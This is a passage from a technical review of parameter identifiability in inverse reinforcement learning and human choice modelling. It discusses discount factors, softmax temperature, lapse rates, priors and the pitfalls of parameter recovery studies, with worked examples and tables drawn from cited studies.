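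A deadline provides a similar restriction. Suppose everyone has to retire after a certain year, and staying is worth −0.5 every year. In the last year there is no future to consider, so the log-odds of staying are −0.5 and 38% stay. The year before, workers also count the value of having that last choice, which is log(1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.474. With γ = 0.9, their log-odds are −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.474 = −0.07, so 48% stay. The difference between the two years gives γ, as long as the work is equally unpleasant in both. Cao and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with a deadline and a known γ: a reward that doesn't change over time can be determined up to a constant if the final reward is known and actions affect the future in sufficiently varied ways.

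Present bias makes identification harder. In the usual model, people multiply all future value by an extra factor b, so the weights on this year and the next two are 1, bγ and bγ². If the last choice is next year, comparing jobs A and B identifies only the product bγ. A worker with b = 1 and γ = 0.9 looks almost the same as one with b = 0.92 and γ = 0.98. To separate them, the researcher needs another restriction that involves rewards two years ahead, where the weights are 0.81 and 0.88. If there are further choices after next year, the retirement rate also no longer measures value directly. It reflects how workers will value staying next year, when they will be biased towards that year, but this year they weigh the later years differently.

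Cao and colleagues' result about two discount factors identifies the reward, not γ. Suppose the student's course gives unknown rewards r₀ and then r₁, while the job gives a known reward of 1. A student with γ = 0.9 picks the course 69% of the time, and another with the same rewards and γ = 0.5 picks it 50% of the time. Their log-odds of picking the course are r₀ + 0.9r₁ − 1 = 0.8 and r₀ + 0.5r₁ − 1 = 0, which give r₁ = 2 and r₀ = 0.

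But the researcher must know both discount factors to do this calculation. If the researcher believes that the second student's γ is 0.6, the calculation gives r₁ = 2.67 and r₀ = −0.6, and the fit is just as good. Changing the environment doesn't always reveal γ either. Suppose the first student also faces a version of the course with a 50% chance of being cancelled before the final payment. Comparing choices in the two versions gives r₀ and the product γr₁, but not γ and r₁ separately.

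Even if both discount factors are known, the two situations need to differ enough for the reward to be estimated accurately. Cao and colleagues note that the reward is estimated by solving a system of linear equations, and that small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can cause large errors in the reward if the system is close to having several solutions.

### Wrong temperatures and wrong discount factors

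Because γ is so hard to estimate, researchers often assume a value. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that assuming the wrong β causes no error in the inferred reward by their measure, but an arbitrarily small error in γ can lead to a seriously wrong reward.

Their measure compares how two rewards rank policies. It first removes shaping, along with changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same, by replacing each reward with the smallest equivalent one. It then divides each result by its length and takes half the distance between them. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that the rankings are opposite. The theorem about γ says that no guarantee of an error below 0.5 is possible. (Skalse and Abate describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal,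 but by their formula orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. That is still a large error.)

A wrong β only rescales the estimated rewards, and dividing by length removes that change in scale, which explains the tolerance for this error. A researcher who wants to know how much someone cares about a reward would still get the wrong answer.

Shaping can turn a small error in γ into a wrong ranking. Suppose the student's γ is 0.9 but the researcher assumes 0.91. A course that pays 0 and then 1.98 fits the choices, and so does one that costs 91 and then pays 101.98, because both are worth about 1.8 at the assumed γ. The second course is the first plus a loan of 91 that is repaid as 100. At the student's true γ, the first course is worth 1.78, still more than the job, which pays 1, but the second is worth only 0.78, so the ranking is wrong. The error of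 0.01 in γ is multiplied by the loan's repayment, and the choices don't limit how large that repayment can be.

This worst-case result assumes that the researcher knows the policy exactly and that the method may return any reward that fits, so a single bad case is enough to rule out a guarantee. It holds for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents in any environment where actions affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward satisfies the restriction. In the student's case, if every payment must be between −10 and 10, every course that fits at γ = 0.91 is worth between 1.7 and 1.9 at γ = 0.9, and the ranking stays the same.

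A small error in γ isn't always serious in practice, but it matters more as γ approaches 1. Raising γ from 0.90 to 0.91 increases the value of a permanent gain of 1 per step from 10 to 11.1, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 increases that value from 50 to 100. Skalse and Abate prove the same negative result for wrong assumptions about how actions change the state. They leave open whether the result extends to hyperbolic discounting.

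A wrong β can be tolerated only if the error is the same in every state. If someone's β is 1 in most states but 0.5 in stressful ones, a fit with a constant β will halve the value differences in the stressful states. This changes the relative sizes of the rewards, not just their scale.

### Planning depth instead of discounting

Some models explain short-sighted behaviour by limited planning depth instead of a low γ. The two are interchangeable for a steady gain. A person with γ = 0.99 who looks only ten steps ahead values a gain of 1 per step at 9.56, as does someone with γ = 0.895 who looks ahead forever. But the first person ignores a single reward 11 steps away, while the second discounts it to 30% of its size.

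In their study of pedestrians, Kim and colleagues fixed γ at 0.99 and let planning depth vary with the situation. Their model has one policy for each of four depths (2, 3, 5 and 10 steps in the pedestrian task). A component called the router sets the probability of each depth in each state. Every policy adds a learned estimate of the value beyond its last step, so depth isn't a hard limit.

Potential shaping is no longer neutral for a planner with limited depth, because after h steps the term γ^hΦ of the final state remains, and it differs between depths. Kim and colleagues therefore left the shaping term out of their reward. The standard method they compared it with includes one, and for the median pedestrian in one training run, the variance of this term was 41% of the variance of the whole learned function. Leaving it out is an assumption, since a flexible reward can still absorb some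 shaping without a separate term. The rewards from the two methods correlated at about 0.75 in the pedestrian task, compared with about 0.80 between runs of the new method. The estimate is therefore fairly stable, but both methods could share the same error.

Their recovery test refitted only the router and also covered 47 people in a simulated highway task. The table compares how much depth shifted near a vehicle and how much it varied in the two tasks.

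| | Pedestrian task | Highway task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation of true and recovered depth shift | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Rank correlation of true and recovered variability | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Median size of depth shift in the fitted models | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Median size after refitting, if the true shift is zero | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Median variability in the fitted models | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Median variability after refitting, if the true value is zero | 0.25 | 0.16 |

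The depth shift was recovered better than variability in both tasks. When the true variability is zero, random errors in the router can only push the estimate of variability up, because it can't be negative. Errors in the depth shift can go either way, so they partly cancel when averaged over people, although they still inflate its typical size.

This affects how far to trust the correlations with personality. The highway depth shift correlated at 0.42 with motor impulsivity after controlling for task score. In data simulated from the fitted models, the recovered shift still correlated at 0.28, while simulations without state dependence gave correlations between −0.19 and 0.11. So this correlation is harder to dismiss as an artifact than the one between variability and anxiety. But the highway shift reproduced poorly between training runs, with rank correlations of only 0.17 to 0.28.

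The test can't show whether a change in planning depth is really a change in noise. Kim and colleagues warn that choices that become noisier only near a vehicle can also produce a depth shift. Near vehicles, the two shallower of their pedestrian policies step back or sideways about 5% of the time, and the two deeper ones about 20%. Someone who plans only a few steps ahead but picks one of the five actions at random on a tenth of occasions would make these moves about 10% of the time. From those moves alone, the router would attribute about a third of this person's choices to deeper planning. To check for this, a recovery study would have to simulate people with a known reward, planning depth and noise level, and then refit all three parameters together.

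## Lapses and the limits of very noisy or very consistent choice

Under the softmax rule, mistakes become very rare as choices get easier. Someone with β = 2 picks the worse option 27% of the time when ΔV = 0.5, but only about once in 3,000 choices when ΔV = 4. Real people slip more often than that, because their attention wanders or they press the wrong key. Many models therefore add a lapse rate, ε, which is the share of choices that a person makes at random whatever the values are. With two options, half of the random choices land on the better one anyway, so

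P = ε/2 + (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−βΔV))

When ΔV is close to zero, this is approximately 1/2 + (1 − ε)βΔV/4, so ε and β affect hard choices only through the product (1 − ε)β. The two people below both have a product of 2.

| Value difference, ΔV | β = 2, ε = 0 | β = 2.5, ε = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 83.9% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 90.0% |

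Distinguishing lapses from softmax noise with 95% accuracy would take about 25,000 choices at a value difference of ΔV = 0.5, but only about 30 at ΔV = 4. Easy choices separate the two because softmax mistakes almost disappear, and the remaining error rate is ε/2, where ε is the lapse rate.

The same holds when a researcher estimates both parameters. For the person with lapses, the large-sample formula gives the following for 100 choices at each of two value differences:

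| Value differences | Spread of β (true value 2.5) | Spread of ε (true value 0.2) | Correlation between errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 1 | 1.56 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 and 4 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.35 |

Perception researchers have the same problem when they fit curves of this shape to judgements of faint stimuli. The documentation for the Palamedes Toolbox, software for such fits, warns that the curve's location, slope and lapse rate become highly redundant in badly collected data.

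A lapse rate ε doesn't help separate β from reward scale. It has no units, so multiplying every reward by c and dividing β by c still leaves every choice probability unchanged.

### Leaving lapses out

If the model has no lapse rate, it has to explain mistakes on easy choices with a lower β. The maximum likelihood estimate of β is the value at which

Σ ΔV × (y − P) = 0

where y is 1 if the person took the better option and 0 otherwise. Each mistake pulls β down by ΔV × P, and each correct choice pushes it up by ΔV × (1 − P). At β = 2.5 and ΔV = 4, a mistake pulls with a force of 4 and a correct choice pushes with a force of 0.0002, so one mistake outweighs about 20,000 correct choices of the same kind.

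Suppose someone makes 50 hard choices with ΔV = 0.5 and gets 39 right, and makes 50 easy choices with ΔV = 4 and gets them all right. The estimate of β is 2.5. If the person slips on two of the easy choices, the estimate falls to 0.97. The fitted model then predicts 62% correct on the hard choices, where the person got 78%. A model with a lapse rate would fit both error rates exactly, with ε = 0.08 and β = 2.8.

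Slips lower the estimate more for more consistent people. Someone with 46 of the 50 hard choices right would have β = 5 without slips, but the same two slips reduce the estimate to 1.26. This person is twice as consistent as the other, but their estimates differ by only 30%.

If the researcher has fixed β at 1, the estimated rewards shrink instead. When the only free parameter is an overall reward scale, it falls from 2.5 to 0.97, and the relative sizes of the rewards stay the same. But IRL often estimates a separate reward for each outcome, and then large differences shrink the most. In the example, the true differences are 1.25 and 10 in units where β = 1. The error rates of 22% and 4% give estimates of 1.27 and 3.18, so the ratio between the differences falls from 8 to 2.5. With a lapse rate of 10%, no estimated difference can exceed ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 in a large sample, however strongly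 the person prefers one outcome.

### Recovery with up to 25% random choices

*Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models* (Guo, Roelofs and Figner, 2025) reports how much random choices harm recovery. The study simulated 200 people 100 times in each of two tasks. In the first, the simulated people learned over 180 trials when to press a button to win money or avoid losing it. In the second, they made 60 choices between a smaller, sooner amount and a larger, later one, using the repaired version of Rachlin's discount function. Guo and colleagues then replaced 0, 5, 10, 15 or 25% of the choices with coin flips and refitted the parameters.

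They compared the ordinary log-likelihood and the lapse model with loss functions from machine learning that penalize confident mistakes less. If p is the probability that the model gave to the observed choice, the log-likelihood's loss is −ln p, which has no upper limit. The alternatives belong to the family

(1 − p^q) / q

which approaches −ln p as q goes to 0 and never exceeds 1/q. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, the absolute error. (Guo and colleagues present "generalized cross entropy" and the "t-log" as two different functions, but they are the same if t = 1 − q.) For the easy mistake above, with p = 0.00005, the loss is 10 under the log-likelihood and 4.3 with q = 0.2.

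The table gives the correlations between true and recovered β.

| Method | Learning, 0% random | Learning, 5% | Learning, 25% | Delay, 0% random | Delay, 5% | Delay, 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Lapse model | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Bounded loss, q = 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
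| Bounded loss, q = 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The bounded-loss rows use the t-log figures. Guo and colleagues name generalized cross entropy with q = 0.2 as the best method for the learning task with 5% random choices, with a correlation of 0.77 for β. But all their figures for that case are identical to those for no random choices, probably because of a copying error.

In the delay task, making 5% of choices random means replacing three out of 60 with coin flips. A coin flip matches the original choice half the time, so only one or two choices per person changed. This halved the correlation for β under the log-likelihood, while the correlation for the discount rate stayed at about 0.7 and fell only to 0.57 when 25% of choices were random.

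β suffers most because every surprising choice pulls it in the same direction. An impatient choice that doesn't fit raises the discount rate and a patient one lowers it, so these errors partly cancel, but both lower β. If everyone's β fell by the same percentage, the correlation would survive. It doesn't, because the size of the fall depends on how consistent the person is and on whether the coin flips happen to land on easy or hard choices.

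The lapse model is the correct model for these data, yet it recovered β poorly in the delay task, even with no random choices. Guo and colleagues suggest that ε and β were too strongly correlated, the trade-off described above. The average estimate of ε was 0.08 when the true value was 0 and 0.28 when it was 0.25. Part of this bias is unavoidable because ε, like the variability of planning depth, can't be negative. In the learning task, the average estimates for the same true values were 0.01 and 0.23.

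The bounded losses also bias β upward, which these correlations don't measure. If someone takes the better option with log-odds L, the predicted log-odds that minimize the expected loss are L/(1 − q). With no random choices, large samples therefore overestimate β by 25% at q = 0.2 and by 43% at q = 0.3. Everyone's β rises by the same factor, so the ranking of people is unaffected, but the values aren't comparable with those from an ordinary fit. At q = 1, where the loss is the absolute error, the factor is infinite. The absolute error is smallest when the model predicts the more common choice with certainty, whatever the true β, which explains why its correlations for β were close to zero in every condition.

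Guo and colleagues also simulated group differences in learning rate. Fitting with the log-likelihood detected a medium-sized difference in 93% of simulations without random choices, but in only 9% when 5% of choices were random. The size of this drop is uncertain because they report the same bounded loss under its two names with different detection rates, 59% and 29%, and that gap is too large to be due to chance in 100 simulations.

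Lapses may also come in runs, as when someone stops paying attention for a while. Dynamic noise estimation allows for this by assuming that people switch between an engaged state and a random one. In the delay task with 5% random choices, it recovered β with a correlation of only 0.34. However, Guo and colleagues had placed the random choices independently, so there were no runs to detect.

### How much a choice reveals about β

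Even without lapses, choices can be too noisy or too consistent to be informative. The sum Σ ΔV × (y − P) is the slope of the log-likelihood as β changes. For a single choice, y has variance P(1 − P), so the slope has variance ΔV²P(1 − P). Adding this up over all choices gives the information about β when the values are known:

I(β) = Σ ΔV² P(1 − P)

The standard error of β is about 1/√I. The factor ΔV² favours easy choices and P(1 − P) favours hard ones, so the best choices for measuring β are in between. For 100 choices with the same value difference, the error as a percentage of β is:

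| βΔV | Probability of the better option | Standard error of β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 55% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 15% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 25% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 68% |

The optimum is at βΔV = 2.4, where the person makes a mistake about once in 12 choices. The values in the last two rows are too optimistic, because at least half of such datasets contain no mistakes.

### Nearly random choice

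When β is close to zero, P(1 − P) is at its maximum of 1/4, so the absolute error in β is actually as small as it can be for the given values. The researcher can tell quite accurately that the person is choosing almost at random. What the data can't determine is the person's rewards. If w is a parameter of the reward, such as the weight on time or a discount rate, the information about it is

I(w) = Σ β² (dΔV/dw)² P(1 − P)

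and the factor β² makes this vanish as β goes to zero.

In the delay-discounting example with immediate amounts of 57 and 97, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.005 barely changes the spread of the β estimates but raises the spread of the k estimates from 0.0025 to 0.023, more than twice the true value of k. Fixing β at 1 wouldn't help, because the estimated rewards would all be close to zero and their ratios would be almost arbitrary.

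Pulcu and Browning (2025) found this limit when they tested parameter recovery for their learning model in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*. Their 70 participants chose between two shapes, each of which brought a win and a loss of up to £1. The model has separate learning rates for wins and losses and a single β. Pulcu and Browning simulated one block of 60 trials, with β from 1 to 36 and learning rates from 0.01 to 0.99, and recovered all three parameters well unless β was very low. If a player expects to win 65p and lose 35p with a shape, the exponent is 0.30β. With β = 1, the player picks that shape 57% of the time, so the choices contain little evidence about what the player has learned. With β = 18, the average value they recovered, the probability is 99.5%.

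This matters for Pulcu and Browning's comparison of learning rates between blocks, because β was lower in blocks with noisier outcomes. When they included β as a covariate, the pattern of learning rates didn't change.

Hunt (2020), in *Modelling variations in human learning in probabilistic decision-making tasks*, simulated people guessing, over 100 trials, how each of four biased coins would land. With a learning rate of 0.1 and β = 0.5, choices were nearly random, and the best fits lay along two edges of the parameter space, with either β or the learning rate near zero. Both edges predict random choice, because the learned values have no effect on choice when β is zero and stay equal when the learning rate is zero. In each case the other parameter can take almost any value.

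Near-random choice can also be part of a sensible strategy. Reverdy and Leonard (2016), in *Parameter Estimation in Softmax Decision-Making Models With Linear Objective Functions*, simulated a searcher so uncertain about the rewards that most of its first 100 choices were effectively random exploration. The confidence intervals for two of the three estimated parameters were many orders of magnitude wider than the parameters.

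### Nearly perfect choice

When choices are very consistent, P(1 − P) shrinks exponentially as βΔV grows. If the person makes no mistakes, every increase in β makes the data more probable, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite and the software returns whatever upper bound the researcher set.

The slot-machine player with β = 10 and ΔV = 0.6 makes no mistakes in 78% of 100-choice experiments, and the estimate of β is then infinite. One mistake gives an estimate of ln(99)/0.6 = 7.7 and two give 6.5, so no dataset gives an estimate near 10. With an upper bound of 30 on β, the average estimate across many simulations would be about 25, and with a bound of 50 it would be about 41. If the researcher fixes β at 1 and estimates the rewards, the reward estimates reach their bound instead.

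The upward bias also occurs in milder cases. Someone expected to make 8 mistakes in 100 choices has log-odds of 2.4 of choosing correctly. Making only 4 mistakes raises the estimate by 0.74, while making 12 lowers it by only 0.45. Reverdy and Leonard found such a bias in small samples when they simulated choices among ten options. After about 100 choices, the spread of their estimates closely matched the large-sample formula. The recovery studies of gambles also found an upward bias. In Hunt's simulations, the estimates for the most consistent people stretched towards higher β. Increasing the task from 100 to 1,600 trials improved recovery, but Hunt still considered the estimates reliable only in a small range.

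Hunt improved recovery by replacing softmax with epsilon-greedy, which takes the best option except for a fixed share of choices made at random. This is the lapse model with an infinite β. Like the constant error term in models of gambling, it has the drawback of ignoring how strongly people prefer an option.

Adding a lapse rate to softmax makes the estimate of β more prone to run off to infinity, because even a mistake no longer guarantees a finite value. In the example with ΔV = 0.6, β = 7.7 with no lapses fits one mistake in 100 choices exactly as well as an infinite β with ε = 0.02. The remedy is to include harder choices. For someone with β = 10, the most informative value difference is 0.24, where 100 choices should include about eight mistakes. Learning tasks often provide such choices without planning, because the learned values keep crossing as outcomes vary. But the lapse rate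 can't be estimated from hard choices alone, so the design also needs some easy ones with a value difference of 1 or more, where softmax with β = 10 would produce a mistake less than once in 20,000 choices.

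## How a recovery study can hide a trade-off or appear to solve it

Recovery studies can report high correlations even for parameters that no amount of data can separate. For example, choices determine only the product of the reward scale c and β. Suppose log c and log β vary independently and equally across simulated people, and each person makes enough choices to determine the product almost exactly. A search that always starts from c = β = 1 then returns √(cβ) for both parameters. The log of this estimate is the average of the true log c and log β, so it correlates at 0.71 with each. If the standard deviation of log β is three times that of log c, the correlation is 0.95 for β and 0.32 for c.

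Many researchers would accept a correlation of 0.71. *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences and a preliminary test* (Oba, Katahira and Ohira, 2021) describes correlations above 0.55 as good.

### Starting the search at the true values

The correlations are even higher if each search starts at the true values. The log-likelihood is constant along a flat ridge, so the search tends not to move along it. In the earlier example with three options and 200 choices, chance shifts the estimated product by about 11%. A search that starts at the true values therefore ends with c and β each wrong by only about 5%, even though the data contain no information about either one separately.

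Starting a fit at the true parameter values does no harm if the likelihood has a clear peak and the algorithm finds it. Olschewski and colleagues started their fits to gambles this way but report similar results from random starting values.

Researchers can check for this problem by refitting the same dataset from widely scattered starting points and comparing all the solutions that fit equally well. Keeping only the best fit, as is usually advised, hides a flat ridge, because rounding determines which solution is kept and the researcher never sees the others. Using one random start per dataset isn't enough either. In the example with c and β, true and recovered values would still correlate at 0.5 if the starting points varied as much as the true values.

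The fitting algorithm can matter in the same way as the starting point. *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models* fitted ten datasets with both a standard search algorithm and a neural network. The two methods fitted the choices almost equally well but gave substantially different parameter estimates. The network's estimates did better on several criteria, including test–retest reliability, which is a reason to prefer them. But reliability alone can't show that they are correct, because a method that always returns estimates from the same part of a ridge will also look reliable.

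### Priors that supply the answer

A prior assigns a plausibility to each parameter value before seeing the data. Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, tested whether priors can help recover parameters that the data determine poorly. They call a model non-identifiable if changes in some parameters can fully cancel the effect of a change in another, and sloppy if they can cancel only part of it. This distinction is close to the one between structural and practical non-identifiability.

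Spektor and Kellen examined Samuel Gershman's proposal to use the distribution of estimates from an earlier dataset as an "empirical prior" for a new one. This prior limits how far each parameter can vary, but his version contains no information about how the parameters trade off. Any errors in the earlier estimates also carry over into the prior. When they fitted data from 166 people who had each made 100 choices between two options, the learning rates clustered near 0 and 1. Most estimates of β were below 10, with another peak at the upper bound of 50.

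They tested four learning models. The simplest has one learning rate and β. The others add a separate learning rate for disappointments, a "stickiness" parameter for repeating the last choice, or both. For each model, they simulated 1,000 people with parameters drawn evenly from the allowed range and another 1,000 with parameters drawn from the empirical prior. The table shows r², the share of variance common to the true and recovered values.

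| | Even range, no prior | Even range, empirical prior | Drawn from the prior, no prior in the fit | Drawn from the prior, same prior in the fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate, simplest model | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| β, simplest model | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| β, model with all additions | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Stickiness, model with all additions | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

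The correct prior helped in the simplest model but, surprisingly, made recovery of β and stickiness worse in the largest one. A likely reason is that the method returns the single most probable value, which can jump to one of the prior's sharp peaks, and the prior for stickiness had three. The wrong prior reduced r² for stickiness from 0.73 to 0.43.

Changing the experiment worked more consistently. In separate simulations of the simplest model, doubling the number of trials raised r² for β from 0.52 to 0.62. Showing players what the other option would have paid raised it to 0.64 without extra trials. But even with 2,000 trials, the average 95% interval for β covered a third of the range from 0 to 50.

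Spektor and Kellen then tried a fully Bayesian version, whose prior includes the correlations between parameters. They applied it to 64 decisions to accept or reject a gamble with equal chances of a gain and a loss. The model has a utility exponent, a loss-aversion parameter and β. In one condition, gains went up to $40 and losses up to $20. The other condition reversed these ranges, which made people much less loss-averse. The table shows results for people simulated from the first condition's prior.

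| Prior used in the fit | r² for exponent, loss aversion and β | Share of 95% intervals that contain the true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.42, 0.74, 0.07 | 59%, 66%, 57% |
| From the other condition | 0.33, 0.72, 0.02 | 44%, 31%, 46% |
| Uniform | 0.29, 0.52, 0.06 | 78%, 78%, 85% |

The wrong prior barely affected r² for loss aversion, but only 31% of the intervals contained the true value. A wrong prior can shift everyone's estimates in the same direction, which leaves their ranking and the recovery plot's correlation almost intact. Researchers can detect this by plotting the errors in the estimates and by refitting with a clearly different prior, because estimates that move with the prior aren't determined by the data.

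The low coverage under the correct prior is odd. If the true values come from the prior used in the fit, 95% intervals should contain them 95% of the time on average, however sloppy the model is. Spektor and Kellen interpret the low coverage as a problem that Bayesian methods don't solve, but a computational fault seems more likely, such as a sampling algorithm that explored only part of the ridge. This makes the gambling results weaker evidence against empirical priors.

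### Simulating too wide a range

The correlation between true and recovered values also depends on how much the simulated people differ. Suppose estimates of β have errors with a standard deviation of 2. If the true values are spread evenly from 0 to 20, the correlation is 0.94. The participants in the learning experiment by Oba and colleagues had estimates of β that averaged 3.5 for gains, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Among people who vary that much, the same errors would give a correlation of only 0.51. (Errors in β are usually smaller when β is low, so the actual drop may be less severe.)

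*Externally Provided Rewards Increase Internal Preference* simulated β from 0.01 to 20 and described correlations above 0.664 as "strong consistency". If β is spread evenly over this range, its standard deviation is 5.8. Knowing an estimate that correlates with β at 0.664 reduces that only to 4.3.

A wide range can also fill the simulation with people who are unusually easy to measure. Spektor and Kellen found an r² for the learning rate of 0.71 with the even range and 0.30 with the realistic one, using no prior in either fit. The even range gives 80% of simulated people a β above 10, so their choices closely follow what they have learned. Most estimates from real data were below 10.

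Simulating from participants' fitted values, as *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* does, keeps the parameter range closer to reality. But fitted values vary more than true ones because they include estimation error. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the fitted values have a standard deviation of 2.24. A recovery study based on them would find a correlation of 0.75 between simulated and recovered values, while the correlation between the real participants' true and fitted values is 0.45.

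It is therefore better to also report the size of the errors. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) does this when it compares designs for measuring how closely choices follow expected utility. Doubling the number of choices with unknown probabilities reduced the typical error by 27%, with a 90% interval from 15 to 39%. Replacing the added choices with an equal number that had known probabilities brought no further improvement.

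### Reporting each parameter on its own

*How the self-concept structures social role learning* reports recovery correlations of 0.948 and 0.996 for two parameters. These figures don't show whether the errors in the two parameters are correlated.

Oba and colleagues did look for this. They found a correlation of −0.243 between the recovered values of β and one of the learning rates, and interpreted it as a possible weak trade-off. But differences between the simulated people dilute this correlation, as they did for the drivers. If the true values are independent, it is approximately

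ρ × √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

where ρ is the correlation between the errors, and r₁ and r₂ are the two parameters' recovery correlations. If both recovery correlations were 0.55, the lowest value that Oba and colleagues mention, −0.243 would correspond to an error correlation of −0.35. If both were 0.8, it would correspond to −0.68. The better each parameter recovers, the stronger the trade-off that a weak correlation can hide.

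A trade-off may also affect only some people. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) plots the recovered learning rate against the true amount of noise in people's choices. Learning rates between 0.1 and 0.3 were recovered well when the noise was low or moderate. When the true rate was above 0.5, the average estimate depended mainly on the noise and hardly changed with the true rate. The noise parameter showed almost no bias, so the problem wouldn't be visible in its recovery plot.

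### Recovering the parameters of a wrong model

A recovery study that avoids all these faults still does not test whether the model is true. The study uses the same model to generate the choices and to fit them, so recovery can succeed even if the model does not describe how anyone chooses.

People often repeat their recent choices whatever the outcome, and many learning models leave this out. In a 2023 online study, 453 people chose between two monster images for 200 trials and could win or lose points on each. The researchers compared a standard model, with separate learning rates for wins and losses and a single β, with models that also allow for repetition. A model in which the influence of earlier choices fades gradually was clearly the best in every comparison. The standard model predicted how often people chose the better option about as well as that model did, but it underestimated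 how often they repeated a choice.

The researchers then simulated people with learning rates of 0.45 for wins and 0.35 for losses and a β of 4, and varied how strongly they tended to repeat choices. When this tendency was typical, the standard model's estimates of the learning rates were about half the true values, and its estimate of β was more than double. This makes sense because someone who sticks with an option after a loss looks like a slow learner who chooses very consistently. Two people who learn equally fast would seem to have different learning rates if one of them repeats choices more.

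Leaving out repetition also affected a conclusion from earlier studies, that people learn faster from outcomes that change often. The standard model reproduced this pattern, but the effect was much smaller in the model with repetition. In the simulations, the standard model produced the pattern even though the true learning rates were the same in both conditions.

A recovery study of the standard model couldn't have found any of this, because none of its simulated people would have had a tendency to repeat choices. To find such errors, researchers need to simulate from a richer model and fit the simpler one. Spektor and Kellen found a similar problem with the starting values of learning. Recovery became much worse when the simulated players' starting values were 0.5 and the fitted model assumed 0, or the other way round.

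Adding repetition introduces a trade-off between its strength and β. In the better model, repetition strength recovered at 0.93 and β at 0.76. The two recovered values correlated at only about −0.18, which by the formula above corresponds to an error correlation of about −0.75. Among the real participants, the two estimates correlated positively, at 0.48 to 0.69, so the trade-off can't explain that relationship.

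### A better fit with poorly recovered parameters

Model comparison doesn't test recoverability either. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) compared 526 utility functions for how people divide money between themselves and another person. They used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favors a high likelihood and few parameters. The best-scoring function has seven parameters: three exponents and four weights, which apply to one's own payoff (self-interest), the other person's payoff (altruism), being behind (envy) and being ahead (guilt).

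The recovery test used 73 simulated people who each made 60 choices. The average correlation was 0.97 for the best one-parameter model, 0.63 for the winning seven-parameter model and 0.44 for the best nine-parameter model. Recovery varied widely between the winning model's parameters. The six-parameter model in the table is the winning model with the self-interest weight fixed at 1.

| Parameter | Seven-parameter model | Six-parameter model |
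| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-interest | 0.83 | fixed |
| Altruism | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Envy | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Guilt | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Exponent for own payoff | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Exponent for other's payoff | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Exponent for inequality | 0.37 | 0.05 |

BIC can prefer a model with such poor recovery because it uses only the model's best fit. With 60 choices, an extra parameter has to raise a person's log-likelihood by about 2.05, which happens when its estimate is about two standard errors from the value at which it has no effect. For an exponent, that value is 1, so an estimate of 1.4 with a standard error of 0.2 would be close to this threshold, even though exponents of 1.1 and 1.7 would fit the data almost as well.

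Even the high correlations in this study need careful interpretation. The simulated self-interest weights were spread evenly from −1 to 1, so a method that recovered only the sign of each weight would achieve a correlation of 0.87, higher than the reported 0.83. About 89% of the real participants had a positive estimate, so the sign distinguishes few of them. The simulated range probably also explains why the six-parameter model did worse. Its simulated people all had the maximum self-interest weight, so their choices gave more information about the exponent for their own payoff and less about their other motives.

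The winning model also contains the trade-off between reward scale and β, because it fits a temperature, τ, as well as four free weights for each person. Stanley and colleagues recognized that the scale was free and added a small penalty, which pulls self-interest towards 1 and the other weights towards 0. They describe this as a way to help the optimizer. But on an exactly flat ridge, even a tiny penalty determines the estimates, unless a bound does so first. Their recovery results don't include the temperature, so we can't tell from them how well the method separated it from the weights.

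Group averages can be reliable even when individual estimates aren't. Stanley and colleagues tested this by repeatedly simulating data from the participants' fitted values. The average exponent for the other person's payoff had almost no bias, while the averages of the remaining two exponents were off by about a third of the standard deviation between participants. These results support cautious claims about the group, but not rankings of individuals by their exponents.

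### A protocol that exposes trade-offs

Over 100 trips, the choices of the driver from the first example determine the sum of the weights on time and distance much better than either weight alone.

1. **Fit one dataset from many random starts.** Keep every solution whose log-likelihood is practically equal to the best, and compare the parameters. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) warns against assuming that an optimizer's answer is unique. Scattered starts can also find a separate second solution, like the one in the earlier example with a five-step delay.

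2. **Simulate many datasets at one fixed truth.** With 500 datasets, chance correlations between errors are usually below 0.1. Repeat this at several realistic truths, including people with low and high β, because a trade-off may appear only in part of the range.

3. **Plot the estimates of each pair of parameters against each other.** A long, narrow cloud reveals a trade-off. Logarithmic axes help with positive parameters such as β, because they often straighten a curved ridge. Estimates that reach a bound belong in the plot, since leaving them out makes the cloud look shorter than it is.

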